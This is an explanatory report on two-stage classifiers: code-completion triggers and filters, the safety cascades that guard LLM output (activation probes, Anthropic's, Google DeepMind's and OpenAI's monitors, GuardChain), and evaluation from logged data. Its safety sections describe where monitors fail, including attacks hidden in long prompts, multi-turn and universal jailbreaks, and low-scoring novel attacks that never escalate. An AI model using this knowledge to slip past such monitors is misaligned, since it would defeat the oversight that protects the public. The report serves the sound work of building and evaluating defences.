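| Useful suggestions that a 10% budget may lose | 490 | 1,210 | 1,840 | 1,090 | 175 |

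On the data with code, the team compared boosted trees with a transformer at budgets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The transformer combined a code model of 100 million parameters with the same kind of telemetry as the trees. The team trained both on about 70,000 generations by 126 users, none of whom were in the test data. A 1% budget allows only about 18 lost suggestions on this test set, so the results at that level are the least certain.

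Neither type of classifier was better on every measure. At some settings, the transformer prevented more generations than the trees, and users lost fewer completed symbols (characters inserted by code completion). But when the trigger prevented many generations, the trees did more to raise the acceptance rate and lower the rate of explicit dismissals. The team attributes this to the transformer reducing the number of shown suggestions by less.

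The choice is again between saving generations and reducing distraction. Suppose programmers accept 300 of 1,000 shown suggestions and each classifier loses 30 of those 300. If one leaves 800 suggestions and the other leaves 900, the acceptance rates are 34% and 30%. The second classifier could still be better if it prevents many more generations or if the 30 suggestions it loses are shorter.

The team then tested boosted trees on all four languages with a 10% budget. For Kotlin, completed symbols fell less when the filter had more of the budget. For PHP, it was better at some settings to give the budget to the trigger. The effects on acceptance and dismissals also varied a lot between languages, so an operator shouldn't assume that the best split for one language will suit another.

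### Did the filter have too little training data?

The PHP result is surprising because the filter has all the trigger's information and more. De Moor and colleagues suggest that the filter's much smaller training set could be the reason. The set is smaller because they collect training data only while the existing classifiers are off, and turning off the filter makes the product noticeably worse for users.

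Microsoft's results give some reason to doubt that a shortage of data is a sufficient explanation. When Mozannar and colleagues trained their second model on only 1% of the training data (1,688 suggestions by their count), its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.75 on 25% of the data and 0.631 for their first model on all of it. This evidence is indirect because it comes from Python and a different set of features. JetBrains' trigger can also get credit for predicting that a programmer will keep typing before the suggestion arrives, a case the filter never judges.

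A lack of data doesn't obviously explain the differences between languages either. PHP has the largest evaluation set and Kotlin the smallest. If the training sets follow the same order, a lack of data should have hurt the Kotlin filter most, but Kotlin is where the filter did well. The paper doesn't give training-set sizes for the four languages, so this is a guess.

JetBrains's measure of the loss suggests another explanation. With the false-negative rate fixed at 10%, every split loses about the same number of useful suggestions, so any difference in completed symbols must come mainly from the length of the lost suggestions. A classifier that predicts acceptance may favour short suggestions, as Microsoft's ranking experiment found. A filter with this bias would hide longer ones and lose more symbols, even if it were better than the trigger at telling useful suggestions from unwanted ones.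 The trigger runs before the suggestion exists, so it can't use the suggestion's length directly.

JetBrains could test both explanations with the kind of data it already has. It could train the trigger on as few examples as the filter to see whether the amount of data matters. To see whether the filter is hiding the longer suggestions, it could compare the lengths of the suggestions each classifier loses.

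## Two-stage classifiers that block harmful output

In this section, a false negative is a harmful request or exchange that the system lets through, and a false positive is a harmless one that it blocks. The first stage checks all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless, so its running cost matters a great deal. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI now all use a type of classifier that costs almost nothing to run.

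### Activation probes

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Activations carry information about the text so far. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses them as its features. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of the activations, as early Copilot's trigger did with its features.

Probes add little computation because the protected model already computes the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

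A probe has the drawback of working only with the model it was built for. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each one, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of three models.

Training a probe is harder than running it, because the probe has to give a score while the model is still writing, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and one is labelled harmful because of what follows, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 50%.

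Anthropic trains the probe with a different weight on each position in the text. If *z* is the probe's logit at a position, the weight is e^*z* divided by the sum of e^*z* over all positions. For example, if the logits at three positions are −4, −4 and +3, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight. The low scores at the start then add almost no penalty if the exchange is harmful, but the high score adds a heavy penalty if the exchange is harmless. This heavy penalty is appropriate because a single flag can stop an answer. Anthropic also averages the logits over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd token can't trigger a flag.

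The length of text to average over matters a lot. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| How the probe combines its scores | Attacks in long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring individual tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

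The probe in the first row misses nearly all short harmful requests in very long prompts because they barely change the prompt's average. Relying on individual tokens can cause false alarms, because a long harmless text gives the probe many chances to produce one high score. The Google DeepMind team chose the probe in the last row for its further experiments. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

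Probes can be surprisingly accurate. Anthropic tested one on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against a small language model trained as a classifier and nearly as few as against one three times that size. This figure may be slightly too low, because an attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the model had written something harmful. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason to let it escalate exchanges rather than block them.

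### Anthropic's first cascade

Anthropic calls its safeguards Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training data from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The original design used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Testers found attacks that were hard to recognise from the prompt or the answer alone, so Anthropic switched to a single classifier that reads both together. The single classifier needed 50% more compute, so Anthropic built a cascade to reduce compute use.

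Both stages of this first cascade are language models. The second is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first costs about a third as much to run. The first stage checks everything and escalates about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost of an exchange is

cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

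The first stage accounts for 77% of the total cost (0.333 ÷ 0.433), so escalating fewer exchanges would save little. Halving the escalation rate to 5% would cut the total by 12%, and escalating nothing would cut it by only 23%.

By this calculation, the cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the second stage on everything. The measured gain seems to be smaller. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced, but the updated second-stage model accounts for a factor of 3, leaving a factor of 1.8 for the cascade.

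Anthropic tuned the two stages to control different errors. It set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests, which limits false negatives. It set the second stage's threshold so that this stage alone would flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations in WildChat, which limits false positives.

### Replacing the first stage with a probe

The production system uses a probe as its first stage, which adds almost no compute. Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment that recorded the classifiers' decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute was about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's. The second stage accounts for almost all of this, so halving the escalation rate would nearly halve the total.

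Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the added compute at about 1% if the system protects Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, since the second stage would use the same amount of compute but the model itself would use less.

The system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. Fewer than one in 100 escalations would end in a refusal, so a first stage that could only block would have been unusable at this threshold.

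For escalated exchanges, the final score is the weighted average described earlier (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier). In an offline test with equal weights, the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute, which implies that only about 1% of exchanges reached the classifier. At the production escalation rate of 5.5%, compute use falls by a factor of about 18 rather than 100.

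Some false negatives come from bugs in the surrounding software rather than from scores or thresholds. During development, Anthropic found that such bugs could let attacks through, however good the classifiers were. It recommends testing the system end to end.

### How much better is the production system?

To compare its designs, Anthropic offered testers rewards of up to $35,000 for a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Anthropic counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The table gives compute relative to the original design.

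| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

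The saving in compute is large and follows directly from the design. The evidence on errors is weaker.

The production system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but its one vulnerability in 198,000 queries can't be statistically distinguished from the first cascade's five in 569,000. If the two systems were equally robust and the six vulnerabilities fell at random among the 767,000 queries, the production system would have one or none about half the time. Even if it were only as robust as the original design, which had 13 vulnerabilities, a result this good would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

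Pooling the results for the three newer designs gives better evidence that classifiers should read the whole exchange. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these designs, against 13 in 695,000 to the original. If all the designs were equally robust, the newer ones would do at least this much better about 4% of the time. But this calculation treats queries as independent, and one skilled tester can find several vulnerabilities. Anthropic also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions before it tested the two cascades.

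No tester found a universal attack on the production system, meaning one that made it answer all eight questions in enough detail. Testers in the first cascade's reward programme didn't find one either, but experts working outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Failing to find a universal attack in one round of testing is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

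The production system also refuses slightly more traffic than the first cascade, 0.050% against 0.036%. That is 140 more refusals per million queries, an increase of almost 40%. The cause is unclear because the two systems protected different models at different times. The measurement periods may also differ. The paper attributes the 0.05% to the month of shadow deployment in one place, but elsewhere says the refusal rates come from each system's first week in production.

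The paper's 0.05% refusal rate counts all refused queries, including those that deserved refusal, but Anthropic's summary describes it as the rate on harmless queries. Since harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but it could be lower. The summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system, based on a previously published rate of 0.38%. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

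### Google DeepMind's cascade

Google DeepMind's cascade uses the two thresholds described earlier, so its probe can flag a request by itself. Cases between the two thresholds go to a language model instructed to spot cyberattack requests.

The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest error when the language model decided about 8% of cases, and that error was lower than either classifier's alone. Error here is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Most of the benefit came at low cost, as a setting that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything already had a lower error than Flash.

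The separate results for the probe and Flash suggest why combining them could help.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless lookalikes flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
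| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks from automated testing missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | **2.64%** | **2.04%** |

The probe misses fewer known jailbreaks and fewer attacks in long prompts, while Flash misses fewer attacks that unfold over several turns. A cascade can use these differences only if the probe gives intermediate scores to the cases it would get wrong.

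The improvement from the cascade is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings that Kramár and colleagues compared. They also tried many settings and picked the one with the lowest error on the test data, which tends to make that setting look better than it would on new data. They don't think this is a serious problem, since they varied only one quantity.

A more expensive second stage isn't necessarily better, either. Cascades with Flash had lower error rates than cascades with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level. Pro flagged fewer harmless requests, but it missed 16.0% of short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash.

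### GuardChain and the attacks that never escalate

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested GuardChain, a cascade whose early stages run on ordinary processors. It first checks a prompt against fixed text patterns. If none matches, a simple classifier scores the prompt from the words and character sequences it contains. That score is final unless it falls between 0.35 and 0.65, in which case the prompt goes to Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a graphics card.

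A narrower middle band escalates fewer prompts to the graphics card but misses more attacks (false negatives). With a support vector machine (a standard method for separating two classes) as the simple classifier, the band from 0.35 to 0.65 escalates less than 8% of prompts and misses less than 4% of attacks.

Those figures are for attacks from the nine public collections that supplied the training data. The team also tested prompts with disguised spelling, and attacks from five collections it hadn't used to train the simple classifiers. In the next table, the simple classifier is LightGBM, a type of boosted decision tree. F1 combines recall (the share of attacks caught) with precision, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

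| Test prompts | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | GuardChain, margin 0.05 | GuardChain, margin 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections | 0.968 | 0.960 | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| Disguised spelling | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.941 |
| New collections | 0.412 | 0.981 | 0.478 | 0.573 |

On the familiar collections, the full pipeline does worse than either of its classifiers alone, probably because of the fixed patterns. These decide 18% of prompts before LightGBM runs, and adding them lowers F1 from 0.968 to 0.909 even without the last stage. That drop corresponds to roughly 400 more mistakes among 5,924 prompts. The extra mistakes are presumably harmless prompts that matched a pattern, and no later stage can correct them.

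False negatives are the main problem on the new collections. LightGBM relies on vocabulary, and it often gives an attack a confidently low score when the wording is unlike anything in its training data. Before the last stage, the pipeline missed 2,307 of 3,196 attacks, or 72%. Majhi and colleagues describe all of these as scored too confidently to escalate, but they also report that Mamba recovered 397 of them. About 1,910 attacks, or 60%, therefore got through the complete pipeline, nearly all without reaching Mamba.

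Mamba alone caught 97.5% of the same attacks, so most of these misses come from the decision not to escalate. The comparison makes Mamba look somewhat better than it is, because only 100 of the test prompts were harmless. Its reported precision implies that it flagged about 41 of those 100. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 0.985, slightly higher than Mamba's.

A wider band helps against new attacks, as the last row of the table shows, but only against those near its edges. An operator who chooses the band using familiar attacks would see almost no difference between the two margins and might reasonably pick the narrower one.

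GuardChain also shows that the first stage can account for most of a two-stage classifier's cost. Its first stage, LightGBM, costs $2.77 per million requests, and its second, Mamba, costs $6.80. When 1.9% of prompts reach Mamba, LightGBM makes up about 95% of the combined cost. The support vector machine costs $0.17 per million requests and is almost as accurate on familiar attacks.

### Do the two stages make the same mistakes?

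Majhi and colleagues designed GuardChain partly because its classifiers seemed to fail on different prompts. On the familiar collections, only 23% of the errors made by the support vector machine and Mamba overlapped. That is still far more overlap than chance would produce, although Majhi and colleagues describe the two sets of errors as disjoint.

The support vector machine misclassified about 225 of the 5,924 prompts and Mamba about 249. If 23% of all the misclassified prompts were misclassified by both, then both got about 89 prompts wrong, compared with the nine or so expected if their errors were independent. Some prompts are evidently hard for both classifiers or mislabeled.

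OpenAI's monitor checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. OpenAI reports the share of harmful examples caught by each check and the share caught overall. The overall share is higher than either of the others, so OpenAI presumably counts an example as caught if either check flags it. The table converts these shares to false-negative rates and assumes that the two checks cover the same examples.

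| | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed by both, if independent | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In biology, the second check catches about half of what the other misses. In cybersecurity, it adds almost nothing. The monitor misses 20.2% of examples when it checks the answer, and checking the prompt as well reduces that by only 0.8 percentage points. Some overlap between the two checks is natural because the same monitor makes both, whereas Anthropic's probe and classifier use different information.

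### Detecting a topic or detecting misuse

OpenAI describes the safeguards for its ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that only determines whether the content is about biology. This is an easier task than looking for misuse, which is what Anthropic's first stage does. If the content is about biology, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem before answering) decides whether it is dangerous.

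A topic classifier doesn't have to judge intent, so it should still send a biology request worded to seem innocent to the second tier, whereas a misuse detector might clear it. A topic classifier could therefore be less vulnerable to the confident mistakes in GuardChain, although an attacker who hides the subject itself could defeat both kinds of classifier.

The disadvantage is that nearly all legitimate biology content also reaches the second tier. OpenAI's classifier caught 96.0% of biology content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. For every 100 biology items, it escalates 96, along with about 34 items on other subjects. If 3% of a chatbot's traffic were about biology, the classifier would escalate about 3.9% of all traffic, less than Anthropic's probe does. In a product for biologists, it would escalate nearly everything, and the cascade would save almost no computation.

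The second tier's task is also harder, because a topic classifier doesn't distinguish dangerous biology from homework. OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on difficult examples, including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful examples, and 64.7% of its flags were correct.

Multiplying the two recall figures (0.960 × 0.838, or 80%) does not give a reliable estimate of how much harmful biology content the system catches. The 96.0% is a share of all biology content, most of it harmless, and the share of harmful biology content that reaches the second tier could be higher or lower. OpenAI also tested the topic classifier on examples that resemble everyday traffic, but tested the monitor on examples chosen because they were hard.

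### OpenAI's monitors in 2026

The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, describes a first tier with more than one topic classifier. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, use activation-based classifiers alongside an updated version of the older kind. The system escalates content if any of them flags it, which reduces false negatives in the first tier but increases escalations.

Sol and Terra also have a separate misuse detector for higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a second check examines it, then either resumes the answer or stops it permanently. Pausing makes it less likely that the user reads harmful text before the second check finishes, but every false alarm delays the answer.

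OpenAI no longer gives separate results for each tier. The GPT-5.6 card reports only the complete monitor's recall, which was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult test set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes the same two-tier design and also reports end-to-end performance. These figures don't show whether the topic classifier or the reasoning monitor missed a given case. Lowering the first tier's threshold would help only with cases the topic classifier missed.

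Recall may be lower for cybersecurity because attack requests resemble legitimate security work, a difficulty that Kramár and colleagues also describe. Recall on a fixed test set can also overstate protection against attackers who adapt. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards with access that real attackers lack, including the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on its verdicts. In every round, the institute found, often within hours, attacks that worked across many cybersecurity requests. OpenAI worked to fix these attacks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

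The GPT-6 Astra card includes an outside biology test that measures both kinds of error. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent the protected models requests they should refuse and harmless ones they should answer.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (false negatives) | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Harmless requests refused (false positives) | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra's safeguards missed about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. A response counts as a refusal in this test if the model itself declines or avoids the question, so the change can't be attributed to the monitors alone. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers it counted as non-refusals varied considerably in how dangerous they were.

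## What logged data can show before deployment

In replay, engineers run a new trigger or filter on stored cases before deployment and compare its decisions with what people did at the time. Replay takes few resources and puts no user at risk, but the log records only what happened under the old system. In code completion, a false negative is a useful suggestion that a classifier blocks.

### What replay does well

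Replay lets two classifiers judge the same cases. Suppose a log from a period without any filter contains 1,000 accepted suggestions. Filter A would have blocked 100 of them and filter B 80, including 70 that both would have blocked. That leaves 30 that only A would have blocked and 10 that only B would have blocked. If the filters were equally likely to block an accepted suggestion, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. If the engineer had instead tested each filter on a different 1,000 accepted suggestions, a gap between 10% and 8% could easily be luck, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 12% of the time.

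Replay is also good for setting thresholds. Mozannar and colleagues used one part of Microsoft's Copilot log to choose thresholds at which programmers would have rejected 95% of hidden suggestions. When the same thresholds were applied to another part, the share was between 94.7% and 95.3%. Both parts came from the same two weeks, so we can't infer how well the thresholds would work months later.

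Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a harder test at the payments company Stripe, whose classifier blocks payments that look fraudulent. Stripe trained the classifier on payments from January to September and tested it on October's. It left out November and December because cardholders can take two months to notice and dispute a fraud. Engineers can see within seconds whether a user accepts a code suggestion, but they also have to wait to learn whether the user kept the code.

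How the engineer divides the log determines which users the result applies to. Mozannar and colleagues' second model had an AUC of 0.780 on programmers who were not in its training data. When they trained it on other sessions by the same programmers and included each programmer's identity as an input, the AUC rose to 0.795. The lower figure is the one to use for new customers. An engineer can also replay the log separately for each language, which is how JetBrains found that the best split between trigger and filter differs between Kotlin and PHP.

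### Suggestions without a verdict

Replay works when the engineer knows everything that happens between the change and the result. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of image recognition. Once someone has labelled the photos, an engineer can calculate the error of any classifier on them, even one that has never been used.

A log from a live filter can test a stricter threshold but not a looser one. If a new filter hides a suggestion that the old one showed, the log records how the programmer responded to it, so the engineer knows what would have been lost. If the new filter shows a suggestion that the old one hid, nobody knows what the programmer would have done with it. For the same reason, the log can test a completely different filter only as an addition to the old one, not as a replacement.

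Courts have the same problem with bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City, some of whom judges jailed until trial. Only released defendants could miss a court date, so the researchers could work out what would have happened if judges had jailed more people, but not what the jailed people would have done if released.

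*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, names this problem and offers a partial solution, contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. In New York, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so the people lenient judges release include many whom a strict judge would have jailed. A researcher can take the lenient judges' cases, have an algorithm choose some of the released people to jail, and count the missed court dates this would have prevented, using only outcomes already in the data.

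Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges jailed defendants at a rate 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and their defendants missed 18.7% fewer court dates. If the stricter judges had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with a rate only 6.3 points higher.

A completion tool with several filter settings is a bit like a court with several judges. Users of JetBrains' "Creative" setting see suggestions that the default setting hides. But they chose that setting, presumably because they like more suggestions, so other users might not accept those suggestions as often. Contraction would work better if JetBrains assigned the settings at random.

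Logged data has a larger gap for a trigger than for a filter, because a blocked request leaves no suggestion to judge. The operator could generate suggestions for blocked requests in the background and compare them with what the programmer typed next. However, this uses the computation that the trigger is supposed to save, and a close match doesn't prove that the programmer would have accepted the suggestion.

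### How a live filter spoils its own training data

After a year of blocking payments, Stripe trained a new fraud model with the same method, the same features and the same amount of data. It did much worse than the first model, both in testing and production. The first model had been blocking the payments that looked most fraudulent, so their outcomes were missing from the new training data. Manapat doesn't think changes in fraudsters' behaviour explain such a large drop.

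The same thing can happen in code completion. If a filter learns to hide suggestions that just repeat the line above, the next log will contain hardly any of them, and a new filter trained on that log won't learn that programmers dislike them. If the new filter replaces the old one, the repetitions will come back. This is why de Moor and colleagues turn off JetBrains' classifiers before they collect training data.

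Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. According to De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, they can fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. The usual correction gives extra weight to kinds of cases that are rare in the sample. It fails with a fixed threshold because the log contains no suggestions below the threshold to reweight.

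De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision. An engineer could similarly assign the label "unwanted" to every suggestion that doesn't compile. This doesn't help with suggestions near the threshold, the ones people would disagree about.

### Good requests that look bad because the model was slow

JetBrains probably counts stale generations, which arrive too late to be shown, as negatives for its trigger. This makes sense as long as the large model's latency stays the same.

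Suppose the tool makes 1,000 generations. At JetBrains' rates, 310 appear and programmers accept 96. Suppose 400 of the other 690 went stale, but a faster model would have delivered them in time and programmers would have accepted 31% of them. The faster model would then add 124 accepted suggestions, for a total of 220. Based on the old log, a trigger that blocked those 400 requests would lose no accepted suggestions, but with the faster model it would lose 124 of the 220, a false-negative rate of 56%.

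A more capable model has a similar effect, because programmers will accept suggestions where they used to reject them. An operator who changes the large model should therefore collect new labels for the trigger. Recording stale cases separately from rejections lets an engineer replay the log with and without the stale cases.

### Users who react to the classifier

Replay assumes that changing one event would not have changed the others. If a programmer accepted a 40-character suggestion that the new filter would have hidden, replay counts 40 lost characters. But the programmer might have typed one more character, received almost the same suggestion and accepted it, losing only one character. Or they might have taken a different approach, which would have changed every later event in the session.

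When de Moor and colleagues replay logs, they can't tell how much the programmer would have written in total. They therefore count the characters that code completion inserted, rather than calculating the ratio of completed code (the share of all characters that completion inserted). Replay can also exaggerate a trigger's savings, since a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing and may set off another request. JetBrains later saw a gap of this kind between replay and a live test.

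Other reactions take longer. Bottou and colleagues, who worked on advert placement in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, point out that too many irrelevant adverts teach people to ignore all adverts. Programmers may likewise read suggestions more carefully once most of the bad ones are gone, and then accept more of the rest. Bottou and colleagues estimate what a change would have done if nobody had reacted to it, and they state that assumption openly.

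*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the behaviour they predict. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds the problem of missing verdicts. Each new model affects how people behave and determines whose outcomes the operator sees, and both effects distort the data for the next model.

### Showing a random share of blocked suggestions

The best way to learn whether programmers would have accepted blocked suggestions is to show them a random sample. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 suggestions and the operator shows a random 2% of them anyway. If programmers accept 9 of these 200, or 4.5%, then about 450 of the 10,000 were probably useful. The usual 95% confidence interval is roughly 160 to 740. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small counts, gives about 240 to 830. Without the random sample, the number could be anything from zero to 10,000.

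To turn this into a false-negative rate, the engineer also needs the number of useful suggestions that the filter let through. If there were 4,000 of these, the rate is 450 ÷ 4,450, or about 10%. Using the first range, the rate could be from 4% to 16%, so 200 suggestions aren't enough to establish whether the filter meets a 10% budget. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many suggestions.

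The calculation uses reweighting. Each randomly shown suggestion had a 1 in 50 chance of appearing, so it counts as 50 blocked ones. Manapat illustrates this with a million invented payments, where a false negative is a fraudulent payment that gets through.

| | Payments | Outcomes known | Frauds among these | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score: always allowed | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
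| High score: 5% allowed at random | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The classifier missed 10,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds, so its false-negative rate is 11%. Without the weights, the rate would come out as 10,000 ÷ 14,000, or 71%. Stripe also uses the weights in training, so the random sample helps correct the next model's training data.

The chance of passing can vary by case. Stripe lets through more of the payments that score just above its blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. This makes the test cheaper and gives the most information about small changes to the threshold, but a few cases can have very large weights.

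Suppose the operator of a code filter shows users 100 of the 2,000 blocked suggestions closest to the threshold and 100 of the other 8,000. Each accepted suggestion then represents 20 suggestions in the first group or 80 in the second. If users accept 20 from the first group and one from the second, the filter blocked an estimated 400 + 80 = 480 useful suggestions. One more acceptance in the second group would raise the estimate to 560.

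Bottou and colleagues limit this problem by discarding the cases with the largest weights and calculating how far off the estimate could be as a result. They report this uncertainty separately from the uncertainty due to sample size. If discarding cases causes large uncertainty, the operator needs to randomise over a wider range, whereas collecting more of the same data is enough to reduce uncertainty due to sample size.

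They also checked the method against measured results. An advert had to score above a threshold to get a prominent place on the page, and for five weeks they multiplied that threshold by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. They used 22 million results pages to estimate the effect of lowering the thresholds by 18%. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages whose thresholds were about 18% lower. The randomisation slightly increased the number of adverts but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

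This is encouraging for filters, which also compare a score with a threshold. But Bottou and colleagues randomized page views rather than users, so the experiment couldn't reveal slow changes in people's habits. The estimates also became much less certain outside the range of thresholds the experiment covered.

If a trigger and a filter each independently let through 2% of what they would otherwise block, a suggestion that both would block has a 1 in 2,500 chance of appearing. It is better to make one random choice at the start of each event and switch off both classifiers for 2% of events, which gives each of those events a weight of 50. JetBrains could collect unbiased training data this way without making the product worse for everyone at once, although the data would accumulate slowly.

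### Harmful output and shadow deployment

In the rest of this section, the positive class is harmful output, and a false negative is a harmful exchange that the system lets through.

Releasing blocked requests at random is not an option here. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month to test the model. That is reasonable because someone can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can take back instructions for building a weapon. People could also exploit random release by repeating a request. If 2% of blocked requests got through, someone who sent the same one 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

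A trained reviewer can read a blocked exchange and decide whether it was harmful, so a safety team can measure false alarms without releasing anything or relying on the user's verdict. Most of the exchanges that lack a verdict are ones the classifier cleared, because a person who received harmful help is unlikely to report it.

A shadow deployment, like Anthropic's, records a classifier's decisions without acting on them. The operator learns how often the classifier would escalate or refuse, how much computation it needs, and whether the surrounding software works on real requests. If an older classifier is still making the decisions, reviewers can concentrate on the exchanges where the two classifiers' decisions differ.

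Shadow deployment doesn't show how many attacks the new classifier misses, because live traffic is unlabeled. It also can't show how attackers would respond, because the classifier's decisions aren't enforced. It is more informative in code completion, where programmers accept or reject each suggestion they see. If no other classifier is blocking suggestions, these include the ones the shadow filter would have hidden.

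### Reviewing a sample of cleared traffic

To estimate missed attacks, reviewers have to read some of the exchanges that the classifier cleared. If they read only the flagged ones, they make an error medical researchers call verification bias, as with the lung scans described earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the concept of verification bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes and links it to selective labels.

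In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) demonstrate Begg and Greenes's correction with 500 hypothetical patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so each cancer found in that group represents ten cancers. The corrected miss rate is 50 ÷ 117, or 43%. The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If a safety team reviewed cleared exchanges mainly from suspicious accounts, the equivalent assumption would fail and the team would overestimate the number of missed attacks. Reviewing a random sample of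 cleared exchanges avoids this error.

The estimate is also very unstable when reviewers find only a few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected miss rate would have been 13%, and if they had found none, it would have been zero. Cronin and Vickers give a real example, a study reporting that a cervical cancer test detected 100% of cases after the correction. A single missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

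Harmful exchanges are much rarer than these cancers, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and the first stage escalates 55,000 exchanges, including 90 of the harmful ones. The other ten are among the 945,000 exchanges it cleared, so its true miss rate is 10%. If reviewers read 10,000 of the cleared exchanges at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones, and would then estimate a miss rate of zero. If they find one, it represents 94.5 harmful exchanges among those cleared, and the estimate would be 51%.

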